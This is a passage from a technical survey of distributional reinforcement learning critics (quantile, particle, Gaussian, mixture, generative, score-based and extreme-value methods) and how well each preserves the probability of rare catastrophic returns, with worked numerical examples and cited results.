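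In practice, the network has to learn an abrupt jump, which in the running example takes the return from -100 to +10 at level 0.01. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions more easily, so IQN first converts the level τ into 64 cosines, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as a way to reduce the bias towards smoothness. The highest-frequency cosine falls from 1 at level 0 to -0.40 at level 0.01, which makes these levels fairly easy to distinguish. At level 0.001 it has fallen only to 0.98. To represent a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe, the network would have to change its output by 110 between nearly identical inputs, and only one in a thousand of its training levels would fall inside that tail.

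Sampling also affects which action the agent chooses. IQN estimates an action's mean from a limited number of random levels, for example 32. Even if it has learned the running example perfectly, it estimates a mean of 10 instead of 8.9 when none of the levels is below 0.01, which happens in 72% of sets of 32. If a safe action always returned 9.5, the agent would wrongly choose the gamble 72% of the time. The problem is smaller for CVaR at level 0.1, because the agent can restrict its draws to levels below 0.1. A tenth of those draws hit the catastrophe, so only 3% of sets of 32 miss it.

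Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Fully Parameterized Quantile Function for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, objected that random levels don't guarantee a better fit than fixed ones. Their agent, FQF, has a second network that divides the levels from 0 to 1 into intervals of unequal width for each state and action. Each point's probability is the width of its interval, and its value is the quantile at the interval's midpoint. Unequal probabilities remove the floor, so two points are enough for the running example if the boundary between their intervals is at 0.01.

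FQF moves each boundary τ_i by gradient descent on the Wasserstein-1 distance, using

$$\frac{\partial W_1}{\partial \tau_i}=2F^{-1}(\tau_i)-F^{-1}(\hat\tau_i)-F^{-1}(\hat\tau_{i-1})$$

where the last two terms are the quantiles at the midpoints of the intervals just above and just below the boundary. Suppose the lowest boundary is at 0.018, so the midpoint below it is 0.009, inside the catastrophe. The gradient is 20 - 10 + 100 = 110, which moves the boundary down. Below 0.01 the gradient changes sign, so the boundary settles at 0.01, as it should.

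However, Yang and colleagues' agent starts with 32 equal intervals, so the lowest boundary is at 0.031 and the midpoint below it is at 0.0156. All three quantiles in the formula are +10, so the gradient is 20 - 10 - 10 = 0 and does not move the boundary towards the catastrophe. The boundary would have to drift below 0.02 before that midpoint fell below 0.01, the catastrophe's probability. The formula also uses the network's own quantile function in place of the unknown true one, and the network trains only at the midpoints. With no midpoint below 0.01, it gets no direct training on the -100. FQF outscored IQN and QR-DQN on 55 Atari games, but those scores depend on the mean.

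### Huber smoothing

The gradient of the quantile loss stays the same size however close the estimate is to the sample. Dabney and colleagues suspected this would hurt neural networks, so they also tested a quantile Huber loss, which is quadratic for distances up to a threshold κ and linear beyond it. Setting κ to 1 raised QR-DQN's median Atari score from 199% to 211% of the human baseline. IQN and FQF use the same kind of loss.

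Smoothing the loss moves its minimum away from the exact quantile. In the running example, with κ = 1 and 200 points, the two lowest points settle at -99.75 and -99.25 instead of -100. This error is harmless here, but κ is in units of return, so the size of the error depends on how the designer scales the rewards.

Suppose the designer divides all rewards by 200, which turns the two returns into -0.5 and 0.05. Every distance is now below 1, so the loss is purely quadratic. A point with level τ settles where

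$$\tau(1-p)(0.05-\theta)=(1-\tau)\,p\,(\theta+0.5)$$

On the original scale, the lowest points are at about -78, -53 and -39, and the rest rise gradually towards +10. The critic's CVaR is -66 at level 0.01, where the true value is -100, and -16 at level 0.1, where the true value is -1. With an unsmoothed quantile loss, rescaling the rewards would only rescale the fitted returns.

### Expectiles treated as samples

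The minimisers of this asymmetric squared loss are called expectiles, and the expectile at level 0.5 is the mean. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* tested a critic that learned expectiles the way QR-DQN learns quantiles. The critic's predicted distributions narrowed with successive updates until each was a single value.

A coin toss between -100 and +10 shows why. With two points, the levels are 1/4 and 3/4, and the expectiles are -72.5 and -17.5. If the previous state leads to the toss with no reward or discounting, its critic treats -72.5 and -17.5 as the two possible returns and calculates their expectiles, which are -58.75 and -31.25. The gap between the two values halves with every step back, from 110 to 55 to 27.5, and is about 0.1 after ten steps. The mean is still -45, but the critic's estimates then show almost none of the risk.

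The paper calls this a "type error" because the algorithm treats a statistic of the distribution as a possible outcome. The expectiles here, -72.5 and -17.5, never occur as returns. The corresponding quantiles are -100 and +10, the two actual results of the coin toss, so the quantile version preserves both. If every distance is below κ, a quantile Huber critic uses the same update as the expectile critic, so it would collapse in the same way.

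The proposed repair adds an imputation step before each update. The algorithm finds a distribution whose expectiles match the stored ones, then uses points from that distribution as targets. In the coin toss, it would recover -100 and +10 from the expectiles -72.5 and -17.5. The repaired algorithm, EDRL, kept an accurate distribution through a long chain of states, while the unrepaired algorithm's distribution collapsed. But the imputed distribution also consists of N equally weighted points, so the resolution floor still applies.

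A newer method, IEQN (Jullien and co-workers, 2025), extends IQN to learn quantiles and expectiles together. According to *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025), IEQN provably converges to the true distribution as the number of estimated levels goes to infinity. This guarantee doesn't establish how well a finite number of levels would represent a rare outcome.

### Quantile crossing

QR-DQN's outputs are separate numbers, and nothing forces the output for level 0.0075 to be at least as high as the one for level 0.0025. If outputs cross, the 200 numbers still form a valid distribution with the same mean, and sorting them is enough to compute CVaR. An agent that averages the first 20 outputs without sorting would miss a -100 in the twenty-first. For IQN, sorting helps less if the agent draws only levels below 0.1, because a bad return stored at a higher level never enters the calculation.

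Zhou and co-workers (2020) built a version of QR-DQN that keeps its quantile estimates in order. Théate and colleagues noted that this technique doesn't carry over directly to IQN or FQF, and proposed a network whose output can only rise with the quantile level. Ordered quantiles define a valid distribution, but that distribution can still assign the wrong probability to a catastrophe.

### Particles trained with MMD or Sinkhorn losses

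Quantiles require each return to be a single number. Some agents collect several kinds of reward, such as for speed and safety, so their returns are vectors with no natural order from worst to best. Critics for such returns usually represent the distribution as a set of equally weighted points, called particles, and minimise a loss between the whole set of predictions and the whole set of targets.

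An MMD critic uses the maximum mean discrepancy defined earlier, whose gradient pulls each particle towards similar targets and pushes the particles away from each other, so they don't all gather in one place. A Sinkhorn critic approximates the Wasserstein distance by adding an entropy term that spreads each particle's probability over several targets. This makes the optimal transport plan faster to compute and the loss smoother. As the entropy term's weight goes to zero, the loss approaches the ordinary Wasserstein loss.

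A different loss can change where the particles go but not how much probability each one has. Take 51 particles and a catastrophe of probability 0.009. With the energy kernel, which is equivalent to the Cramér distance for returns on a line, placing the lowest particle at x between -100 and +10 costs

$$(x+100)\,p^2+(10-x)\left(\tfrac{1}{51}-p\right)^2$$

The second coefficient is larger than the first, so the loss is lowest at x = 10 and the catastrophe disappears, as it did with quantile regression. A narrow Gaussian kernel gives the same result. Wasserstein-2 squares the distances, so it places each particle at the mean of its slice instead of the median, and the lowest particle ends up at -40.5.

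| Exact fit with 51 particles | Lowest particle | Probability of a loss | CVaR at 0.01 | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | -100 | 0.009 | -89 | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein-1 or MMD | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wasserstein-2 | -40.5 | 0.0196 | -40.5 | 0.1 |

The Wasserstein-2 fit fails the tests of probability and severity but gets CVaR at level 0.1 exactly right, so a cautious agent using it would choose correctly. A Sinkhorn critic with squared distances and a small entropy term should behave similarly. But Wasserstein-2 has biased sample gradients, so a critic trained on small batches may not reach this fit.

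Haußmann and Kandemir reduce the effect of the floor by rounding at random. With 128 particles, an outcome of probability 0.005 should get 0.64 of a particle, so their procedure includes it as one target in 64% of updates and omits it from the rest. In one test, the estimate averaged 0.0053 over time, close to the true probability, although each individual prediction can only be a multiple of 1/128. In their tests with catastrophes of probability p between 0.002 and 0.01, particle critics needed about 10/p particles to locate them, which would be 1,000 for the running example. Their own critic instead draws its predictions from a learned density-like model.

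### Sample size and the 2026 theory

More quantiles lower the floor, but the critic then has to estimate more extreme quantiles from the same data. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* analyses a critic that estimates rewards and transitions from n samples per state and action, then repeats the quantile Bellman update until its predictions stop changing. Up to logarithmic factors, the largest error in any of its N quantiles is at most of order √(N/n), so keeping the same guaranteed accuracy with more quantiles takes roughly proportionally more samples.

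Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, found that the effect of extra quantiles on the error bound depends on the reward distribution and the measure of error. If the probability density of the rewards stays above a positive minimum, the error is of order 1/√n for any number of quantiles N, even in the lowest quantile. If the density falls to zero at the ends of the range, the same rate holds for Wasserstein-1 and Wasserstein-2. For Wasserstein-k with k above 2, the bound gains a factor of N^(1/2 - 1/k), which approaches √N as k grows and the measure becomes the largest error in any quantile.

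They also constructed a two-state problem in which this factor is unavoidable, apart from logarithmic factors. At certain values of N, the lowest quantile falls where the density is tiny, and that quantile's variance grows almost in proportion to N. Wasserstein-1 and Wasserstein-2 largely hide this instability, because the lowest quantile has a weight of only 1/N. With 200 quantiles, an error of 110 in the lowest one adds only 0.55 to Wasserstein-1.

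Both papers assume a continuous reward density that is positive everywhere inside the range, so a rare, isolated outcome violates their assumptions. The running example has two separate outcomes and nothing between them. We could meet the requirement by spreading a probability of 0.001 evenly between -100 and +10. The density there would be about 0.000009, and the constant in the √(N/n) bound grows with the inverse of the density, which is about 110,000. The error bound would then fall below 1 only with more than ten billion samples for each state and action.

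These rates also measure the distance to the distribution that the N-quantile critic would learn from unlimited data, not to the true one. With 51 quantiles and p = 0.009, that distribution contains no catastrophe, so more samples would only bring the critic closer to a wrong distribution. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* separately bounds the distance between the N-quantile distribution and the true one. The bound is the largest change in the true quantile function over an interval of length 1/(2N), divided by 1 - γ. For a continuous distribution, it shrinks as N grows. In the running example, the quantile function jumps by 110 at level 0.01, so with γ = 0.9 the bound stays at 1,100 or more for every N.

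For an isolated catastrophe, the error in the lowest quantile is all or nothing. The lowest point goes to -100 if the observed frequency of the catastrophe is above 1/(2N), and to +10 if it is below. With 51 quantiles and a true probability of 0.01, the lowest point is at -100 in 54% of samples of 1,000 returns, and still in only 73% of samples of 100,000, because the threshold of 1/102 is so close to the true probability. With 200 quantiles and 1,000 returns, the lowest point is at -100 in 99.7% of samples and the second-lowest in 78%.

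## Density models, generative critics and fitted tails

Unlike a quantile or particle critic, a critic that outputs a density or generates simulated returns can in principle give a catastrophe any probability, however small, though it may still learn the wrong one.

### Gaussian safety critics

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate safety cost under a limit, and a safety critic predicts that cost. Worst-case soft actor-critic, an algorithm from 2021, learns the mean and variance of the total cost, treats the cost as Gaussian and keeps its CVaR under the limit. For returns instead of costs, the CVaR of a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

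$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu-\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

where φ is the standard normal density and z_α its α-quantile. CVaR is therefore always 1.755 standard deviations below the mean at level 0.1, and 2.665 below it at level 0.01, whatever the true tail looks like.

The running example has a mean of 8.9 and a standard deviation of 10.9. So does a coin toss between -2 and 19.8.

| | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.01 |
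|---|---|---|
| Running example | -1 | -100 |
| Coin toss | -2 | -2 |
| Gaussian critic, for either gamble | -10.3 | -20.3 |

Under a Gaussian critic, both gambles pass a safety limit that requires a CVaR of at least -50 at level 0.01, even though one of them can return -100. Both fail if the limit is raised to -10, including the harmless coin toss.

The mean and variance do limit how low the CVaR can be. At level α, it is at most √((1-α)/α) standard deviations below the mean. At level 0.01 that is 9.95 standard deviations, which gives a bound of -100 for the running example. This equals the example's true CVaR, so no gamble with the same mean and variance has a worse CVaR at that level. At level 0.1 the bound is -23.9, but the true value is -1. An agent that relied on this bound would refuse many acceptable risks.

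The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians is (μ₁ - μ₂)² + (σ₁ - σ₂)². A single sampled return has zero variance, so a critic trained on raw samples with this loss would learn σ = 0, meaning no risk. A Bellman equation for the variance avoids this problem. It sets the variance of the return to Var(r + γμ′) + γ²E[σ′²], where r is the reward and μ′ and σ′ are the mean and standard deviation of the return from the next state.

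A 2022 successor to worst-case soft actor-critic replaced the Gaussian with an implicit quantile network. This removes the fixed relation between variance and CVaR but brings back the steep jump, which is hard for such networks to learn.

### Mixtures

A mixture of two Gaussians with weights 0.99 and 0.01 can represent the running example almost perfectly. Maximum likelihood, which minimises forward KL, also protects a small component once it is in the right place. For each sample, training subtracts a component's weight from its responsibility (the probability that it produced the sample), multiplies the result by the step size, and adds that to the weight's logit. Even if the component at -100 has shrunk to a weight of 0.0001, one catastrophe raises its logit by almost the full step size.

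When the common outcomes are spread out, the critic may not give the catastrophe its own component. Suppose the returns are +10 and -10 with probability 0.495 each and a catastrophic -100 with probability 0.01, all with a standard deviation of 1, and the critic has two Gaussian components. One fit gives the catastrophe its own component and covers both common outcomes with the other, which leaves a forward KL of about 1.6. Another fit gives +10 its own component and covers -10 and -100 with a single wide Gaussian. Its forward KL is lower, at about 1.2, although it puts a probability of only about one in ten billion on returns below -90. A third component would solve this, but the designer has to know to add it.

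A mixture critic can also minimise the integrated squared difference between two densities, which has a closed form for Gaussians. In the running example with standard deviations of 1, leaving out the catastrophe raises this loss by 0.00006, as much as misplacing the common outcome by 0.02, however bad the catastrophe is.

### Adversarial critics and normalizing flows

An adversarial critic has a generator network, which turns random noise into simulated returns, and a discriminator network, which learns to tell them from target returns. Haußmann and Kandemir cite the Bellman GAN of 2019 as an example that generates vectors of returns. With an ideal discriminator, the original adversarial loss minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from P and from Q to their equal mixture. Omitting the catastrophe from the running example gives a divergence of 0.0035, out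 of a maximum of 0.69. Even the best discriminator could then identify the source of a return only 50.5% of the time, so training does little to make the generator produce the missing outcome. Wasserstein versions of the loss also depend on the distance between returns, but small batches can bias them against rare outcomes.

A normalizing flow also transforms noise into returns, but its function is smooth and invertible, so we can compute the density of any return from the density of the noise and the slope of the function. The flow can therefore be trained by maximum likelihood, which minimises forward KL. Alami C. and colleagues instead used a substitute for the Cramér distance, partly because KL doesn't account for how far apart returns are. However, the Cramér distance penalises the loss of a rare outcome only slightly.

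Both kinds of network also have trouble with gaps between possible returns, because their outputs vary continuously with the noise. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, a generator that produces both -100 and +10 must also produce every return in between. With a slope of 1,000, the transition takes up 0.11 of the noise range, so 11% of the simulated returns would be values that never occur. Keeping that share below 0.1% requires a slope above 110,000.

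### Flow and diffusion critics

Several critics from 2025 and 2026 generate a return in many small steps instead of one. A flow critic learns a velocity that carries each noise value towards a return, and a diffusion critic learns to remove noise gradually. Haußmann and Kandemir list four that model a scalar return: VDRL (2025), and DBC, Value Flows and FlowIQN (2026). DBC and FlowIQN use the order of scalar returns, through inverse distribution functions or by pairing sorted noise values with sorted returns. Bellman Diffusion (2024) learns unnormalized density fields on which the Bellman update acts linearly. According to Haußmann and Kandemir, none of these works bounds the error of a learned distribution over vectors of returns, and their October 2026 paper aims to provide such a bound.

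### The score field

Stein variational distributional reinforcement learning (SV-DRL) learns the score of the return distribution, which is the derivative of the log density. It first adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the returns, so that even a distribution of isolated outcomes has a smooth density. The score of a noisy return z is then

$$s_\sigma(z)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid z]-z}{\sigma^2}$$

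where Y is the return before the noise. The numerator is the difference between the best guess of the clean return and the noisy value, so learning the score amounts to learning to remove noise. In training, the algorithm takes a target return, adds σ times a standard normal draw ε, and trains a network to output -ε/σ. It repeats this at many noise levels.

The Bellman update carries over to scores. For a single possible reward r and next state,

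$$s_A(y,\sigma)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\,s_B\!\left(\frac{y-r}{\gamma},\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\right)$$

In the earlier two-state example, with r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the score at A for a return of -89 and noise of 9 comes from the score at B for a return of -100 and noise of 10. If several next states are possible, their scores must be averaged, with each state weighted by the probability that it produced y rather than by its overall probability. Sampling a next state and then drawing y through it gives the right weights automatically.

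A consistency loss trains the network to satisfy this equation. Its targets vary much less than those of the denoising loss at low noise, and a single transition gives an unbiased gradient for either loss. When Haußmann and Kandemir removed the consistency loss, the error rose significantly on four of eight test problems and never fell significantly. When they trained on the consistency loss alone, without using a lagged copy of the network to compute the targets, training diverged in a state that leads back to itself.

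### Why one noise level can misjudge the weights

The network has to learn the score at many noise levels because the score at low noise contains almost no information about how probable each outcome is. Near -100, the density of the running example is 0.01 times a narrow bell curve. The logarithm turns the factor 0.01 into an added constant, and the derivative removes it. The score near -100 is therefore practically the same whether the catastrophe has a probability of 0.01 or 0.5.

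The weights affect the score only between the outcomes, where both bell curves contribute. With σ = 5, that region lies around -45, about 11 standard deviations from either outcome, so training data almost never fall there. A critic that assigned both outcomes a probability of 0.5 would have an excess squared error below 10⁻²⁰. Haußmann and Kandemir prove that for two equally likely outcomes a distance Δ apart, the loss added by a fixed error in the weights shrinks like exp(-Δ²/(8σ²)).

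When the noise is very high, a noisy return contains almost no information about which outcome produced it, so the best guess is close to the mean. The mean is 8.9 if the catastrophe has probability 0.01 and 9.99 if it has probability 0.0001. The critic therefore learns the weights at noise levels comparable to the distance between the outcomes.

The loss at low noise does rise if the critic omits the catastrophe altogether. Returns near -100 still occur in the data, but the critic's score there points towards +10. Multiplied by σ², the squared error is about 0.01 × (110/σ)², which grows without limit as σ falls. The loss at high noise levels corrects the catastrophe's probability.

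In one test, the returns formed two groups with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. A network trained only at the lowest noise level misallocated 0.32 of the probability, compared with 0.056 for a network trained at many levels. On a problem with three groups, the errors were 0.46 and 0.099. Training at a single level close to the distance between the groups recovered the group probabilities on the three-group problem but not on the two-group one, so choosing one good level isn't a reliable substitute for training at many.

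### Sampling without a resolution floor

To generate a return, SV-DRL draws a value from a very wide Gaussian and lowers the noise in steps. At each step it moves the value along the learned score and adds a little fresh noise. The final value is a draw from the critic's predicted distribution.

The network's parameters encode the probability of a catastrophe, and the number of draws affects only how precisely that probability can be estimated. With 100,000 draws, an outcome of probability 0.005 appears about 500 times, and its estimated frequency has a sampling error of about 0.0002. With 128 particles, the smallest nonzero probability that could be represented would be 0.0078. Sampling takes a lot of computation, however. On some test problems the sampler took 512 steps per draw, so 4,096 draws required about two million network evaluations.

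Haußmann and Kandemir prove that the forward KL from the noisy target to the sampler's distribution is at most the sum of a starting error, the score error added up over noise levels, and an error from taking finite steps. Training the score at all noise levels is therefore a mass-covering method. The bound holds for distributions with several separate modes, but it is too loose to guarantee that the sampler keeps a rare outcome. In tests it was 4 to 34 times the actual total variation error, and it can be larger than the catastrophe's probability.

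To choose actions quickly, the critic also keeps a set of Stein particles. Each moves along the score towards more probable returns, while nearby particles push each other apart. This procedure, Stein variational gradient descent, reduces reverse KL as fast as possible within a restricted class of movements. On its own it could leave a small mode without particles, so in most of the table-based experiments the algorithm first replaces some or all particles with fresh Bellman targets. The replacement sets how many particles each mode gets, and the Stein step improves their arrangement within each mode. Without the repulsion, the particles collapsed onto a few points, and the error on two test problems rose by factors of 29 and 204.

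### The rare-event chain

Haußmann and Kandemir tested whether this helps with rare outcomes on a small decision problem with two kinds of reward. A risky action usually leads to a good return of about (60, 20), but with probability 0.002, 0.005 or 0.01 it leads to a catastrophe of about (-80, 40). A safe action returns about (50, 30). Every outcome has a standard deviation of 0.64 in each component. The random branch comes either immediately after the risky action or after two intermediate states, which scale the returns down slightly.

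The three probabilities and two depths make six versions of the problem. On each version, the researchers compared SV-DRL with the best of six particle critics, measuring the error on ten quantities that describe rare outcomes, such as the CVaR at level 0.001 or the probability of catastrophe, and two that describe ordinary outcomes. When every critic used 128 particles, SV-DRL had the lower error in all 60 rare-event comparisons and all 12 ordinary ones. Against particle critics with 512 particles, which need comparable computation, it had the lower error in 40 of the 60 and 10 of the 12. The researchers compared average errors without a significance test, but a repeat with new random seeds again favoured SV-DRL, by a median factor of 5 on the rare-event quantities.

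The table shows the results for a probability of 0.005 and two intermediate states. The middle column gives the best value among the six particle critics for each question. The quantile critic had 1,000 quantiles and learned only one combination of the two rewards.

| | SV-DRL sampler | Best particle critic | Quantile critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in log-probability of catastrophe | 0.16 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
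| CVaR error at level 0.001 | 6.9 | 67 | 62 |
| CVaR error at level 0.01 | 9.7 | 40 | 10 |
| Correct decisions under a limit on catastrophe probability | 100% | 71% | 71% |
| Correct decisions by expected scalarised return | 57% | 48% | 2% |

An error of 0.16 in the logarithm means the estimate is off by about 17%. The particle critics' errors ranged from 4.8, a factor of about 120, to 8.5, which corresponds to an estimate of zero. SV-DRL's own Stein particles had an error of 6.5, so the improvement comes from the sampler. In the last row, where the agent combines the two parts of each return into one number before averaging, even SV-DRL chose correctly only slightly more than half the time.

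The sampler estimated the probability of the catastrophe better than its severity, because it spread the catastrophe over too wide a range of returns. When the researchers fitted the score network directly to draws from the true distribution, without Bellman updates, the fitted mode was also too wide, by a factor of 13 to 15. If the catastrophe in the running example had a true standard deviation of 1 and a fitted one of 14, CVaR at level 0.01 would still be close to -100, but at level 0.001 it would be about -125 instead of -102.

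A 2,048-particle critic trained with a sliced Wasserstein-2 loss, which compares multivariate returns along many one-dimensional directions, showed the opposite pattern. Its CVaR error at level 0.001 was only 0.30, but its log-probability error was 0.26 and it got 96% of the probability-limit decisions right.

The sampler also helped during training. When SV-DRL built its Bellman targets from sampler draws, the learned distribution kept the catastrophe at probabilities of 0.005 and above, even with 32 particles, but lost it at 0.002.

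### Where the sampler fails

The method works poorly on the running example because the outcomes there are exact values, whereas every outcome in the chain has some spread. For two exact outcomes at distance Δ, the steepest slope of the score is close to Δ²/(4σ⁴) when the noise σ is low. With Δ = 110, that is about 3,000 at σ = 1 and 30 million at σ = 0.1. A neural network can't fit such a steep function well, and small errors in the fit make the sampler deviate from the correct path.

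Haußmann and Kandemir observed this in resource gathering, a grid game in which an agent collects items and may die in an attack. The game's returns take only a few exact values. The table gives the error in the log-probability of death with 128 particles.

| Attack probability | Sampler | Stein particles | Best competing particle critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.028 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 7.9 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
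| 0.005 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

At the lowest attack probability, the sampler had almost lost death as a possible outcome, although its format could represent it. SV-DRL therefore uses a rule to choose between its two predictions, the particles and the sampler's output. It reports the particles if they form clusters that are far apart relative to their width, or if a cluster is narrower than the lowest noise level. Otherwise, it reports the sampler's output. The researchers added the second condition after seeing the results on this game, so the game is not an independent test of the rule. With only the first condition, the error at an attack probability of 0.02 would have been 6.8 instead of 0.15.

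On eight other small problems, SV-DRL matched the shape of each group of returns better than the original versions of its competitors did. On the four problems with a single group, every competitor's best result was better than SV-DRL's once the competitors had 4,096 particles, the same as the sampler's number of draws. On a chain with ten kinds of reward, a competing particle method did better when the returns were exact. SV-DRL did better when the researchers added enough noise to the rewards, but it lost this advantage when the competitors got more particles.

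In four simulated robot tasks, an agent with the SV-DRL critic earned about as much reward as soft actor-critic, and its critic matched the shape of the true return distribution best on three. These tests used the particles, not the sampler, and didn't involve rare catastrophes. On a maze that the agent observed as images, SV-DRL came third of four. The evidence that it predicts rare outcomes well therefore comes mainly from one small problem that its authors designed.

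### Extrapolating a tail

Extreme value theory fits a simple formula to the worst returns observed and extends it to worse ones, instead of learning the whole distribution with one flexible model. Hydrologists and insurers have long used the theory to estimate floods and losses larger than any on record.

One first chooses a threshold u, such as the 5% quantile, and measures how far each worse return X falls below it. The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem states that for a broad class of distributions, these shortfalls approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold moves further into the tail. The probability of a return more than x below the threshold is then approximately

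$$\Pr(X<u-x)\approx \Pr(X<u)\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale s sets the typical size of a shortfall, and the shape ξ sets how quickly larger ones become rarer. At ξ = 0 the tail decays exponentially. Positive values of ξ give heavier tails, and negative values give a tail with a definite end.

For instance, suppose 5% of returns fall below 0 and the fitted values are s = 10 and ξ = 0.2. The estimated probability of a return below -100 is 0.05 × 3⁻⁵, or about 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 returns would probably contain no such loss, but the formula still gives an estimate of its probability based on the moderate losses.

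Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, brought this into a distributional critic because ordinary quantile estimates are so noisy in the tail. With n samples, the variance of an estimated τ-quantile is approximately

$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n\,f(\theta_\tau)^2}$$

where f(θ_τ) is the probability density at that quantile. At level 0.01, with a density of 0.001 per unit of return and 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is about 3. If the density is ten times lower, it is about 31.

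Their algorithm, EVAC, keeps the quantile critic for ordinary returns and, for each state and action, fits a generalized Pareto tail beyond a threshold. When it builds a Bellman target, it draws the right proportion of next-state returns from each part. The researchers prove that the fitted tail reduces the variance of the quantile estimates, and they report better results than other risk-averse algorithms on several benchmarks.

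In *EX-DRL*, Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues (2024) applied a similar design to hedging, in which a trader buys options each day to limit losses on a portfolio. They modelled the worst 5% of next-state returns with a generalized Pareto distribution. They chose 5% after trying 1%, 4%, 5% and 6%. They restricted the shape parameter to between 0 and 1 because CVaR can be infinite above 1.

In 5,000 simulated scenarios with a volatility of 0.5, they compared their agent with one that used quantiles alone. When both agents minimised CVaR, a measure of tail risk, at level 0.01, the 1% quantile of the hedging result was -13.0 for the new agent and -14.6 for the quantile agent. The new agent's mean result was slightly worse, at -5.35 compared with -5.25. At level 0.05, the new agent was better on both measures. The quantile agent did slightly better at volatilities of 0.1 and 0.4.

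These figures measure how well the agents hedged, but they don't establish that the critic's tail probabilities were right. The loss as printed gives another reason for doubt, because it averages the errors on tail samples and on ordinary samples separately and then adds the two averages. This would give the worst 5% of returns as much weight as the other 95%, so the trained critic's CVaR at level 0.05 would be roughly the true CVaR at level 0.005. That could make the agent more cautious even if the fitted tail were no more accurate than the quantiles.

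### When the catastrophe is a separate mode

The theorem behind these methods applies only if the worst value in a sample, suitably rescaled, converges to a distribution spread over more than one value as the sample grows. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because the worst value in a large sample is almost always exactly -100.

Adding spread to the outcomes doesn't solve the practical problem. Suppose ordinary returns are Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and a catastrophe near -100 has probability 0.001. If a sample of returns contains no catastrophe, the threshold at the 5% quantile is about 8.4, and the shortfalls below it have a scale of about 0.4. The next table shows the probability the formula gives to a return below -90 for different shapes.

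| Shape ξ | Extrapolated probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10⁻¹⁰⁸ | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000000002 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.000003 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

A Gaussian sample would give a shape parameter near zero, so the estimate would be off by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Even an extremely heavy tail, close to the limit that Malekzadeh and colleagues allowed, gives a probability eight times too low. Ordinary returns between 7 and 8 contain no information about a separate mechanism that produces a return of -100.

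Seeing the catastrophe once in 1,000 returns doesn't fully correct the estimate. With 49 small shortfalls and one of about 108, maximum likelihood gives a shape parameter of roughly 0.6. The smooth fitted tail spreads its probability over moderate losses that never happen, and it gives returns below -90 a probability of less than 0.00001, although the catastrophe made up 0.001 of the sample.

Both deep learning methods also fit the tail to the critic's predicted quantiles, not directly to observed returns, so the fit can't recover a catastrophe the critic has already lost. Their tests suited the theory better than the running example does. In the hedging simulation, the stock price followed a random walk without sudden jumps, so large losses continuously extended the range of smaller ones. For a hazard that strikes all at once, a designer can instead give the catastrophe its own component,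 with a probability estimated from its frequency, and use the Pareto tail only for losses that grow gradually.

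## What repeated Bellman updates do to rare probability

When a critic learns from its own predictions one step ahead, about 50 successive fits must preserve the probability of a catastrophe 50 steps away for it to appear in the prediction for the current state. An error in any of those fits passes to every earlier state.

### Which distances shrink

The Bellman update is a contraction under a given distance if it multiplies the distance between any two sets of predictions, measured at the state and action where they differ most, by at most a fixed factor below 1. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the update is a contraction with factor γ in every Wasserstein distance. Therefore, only one set of return distributions can satisfy the distributional Bellman equation, and repeated exact updates approach it from any starting point.

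Adding the reward doesn't change any of the distances discussed here, and mixing the distributions of the possible next states can't push two predictions further apart than they were at the state where they differed most. The contraction must therefore come from multiplying by γ. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) proves a general theorem that if a divergence shrinks by some factor when all returns are rescaled, and meets some further conditions, the Bellman update shrinks it by the same factor.

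In the two-state example, suppose the critic predicts only +10 at B. The table shows its error at B and its error at A after one exact update with γ = 0.9.

| Distance from the truth | At B | At A | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Wasserstein-2 | 11 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| Cramér | 0.011 | 0.0099 | 0.9 |
| Square root of Cramér | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.95 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
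| Forward KL if Q keeps 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 1 |

Convergence proofs use the square root of the Cramér distance because, unlike the Cramér distance itself, it obeys the triangle inequality. Bellman updates contract it by a factor of √γ. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* proved that this factor still holds when the algorithm splits each updated distribution between grid points. The split can break the contraction in Wasserstein-2 and higher orders, but not in Wasserstein-1.

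Discounting does not reduce the KL divergence between two return distributions. It multiplies every return by γ but leaves the probabilities unchanged, and KL, like total variation and the other f-divergences, depends only on those probabilities, not on the size of the returns.

In a task that never ends, an error measured by KL may therefore never shrink. For example, if a state always leads back to itself with a reward of 0, its true return is 0. If the prediction starts at 1, it is 0.9^k after k updates with γ = 0.9. The Wasserstein distance shrinks towards zero, but total variation stays at 1 and forward KL stays infinite.

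For MMD, the result depends on the kernel. The energy kernel gives the same factor of √γ as the Cramér distance. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, reducing the gap from 110 to 99 has almost no effect, so the squared MMD in the two-state example stays at 0.0002. According to *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026), earlier work had established contraction only for a small set of kernels.

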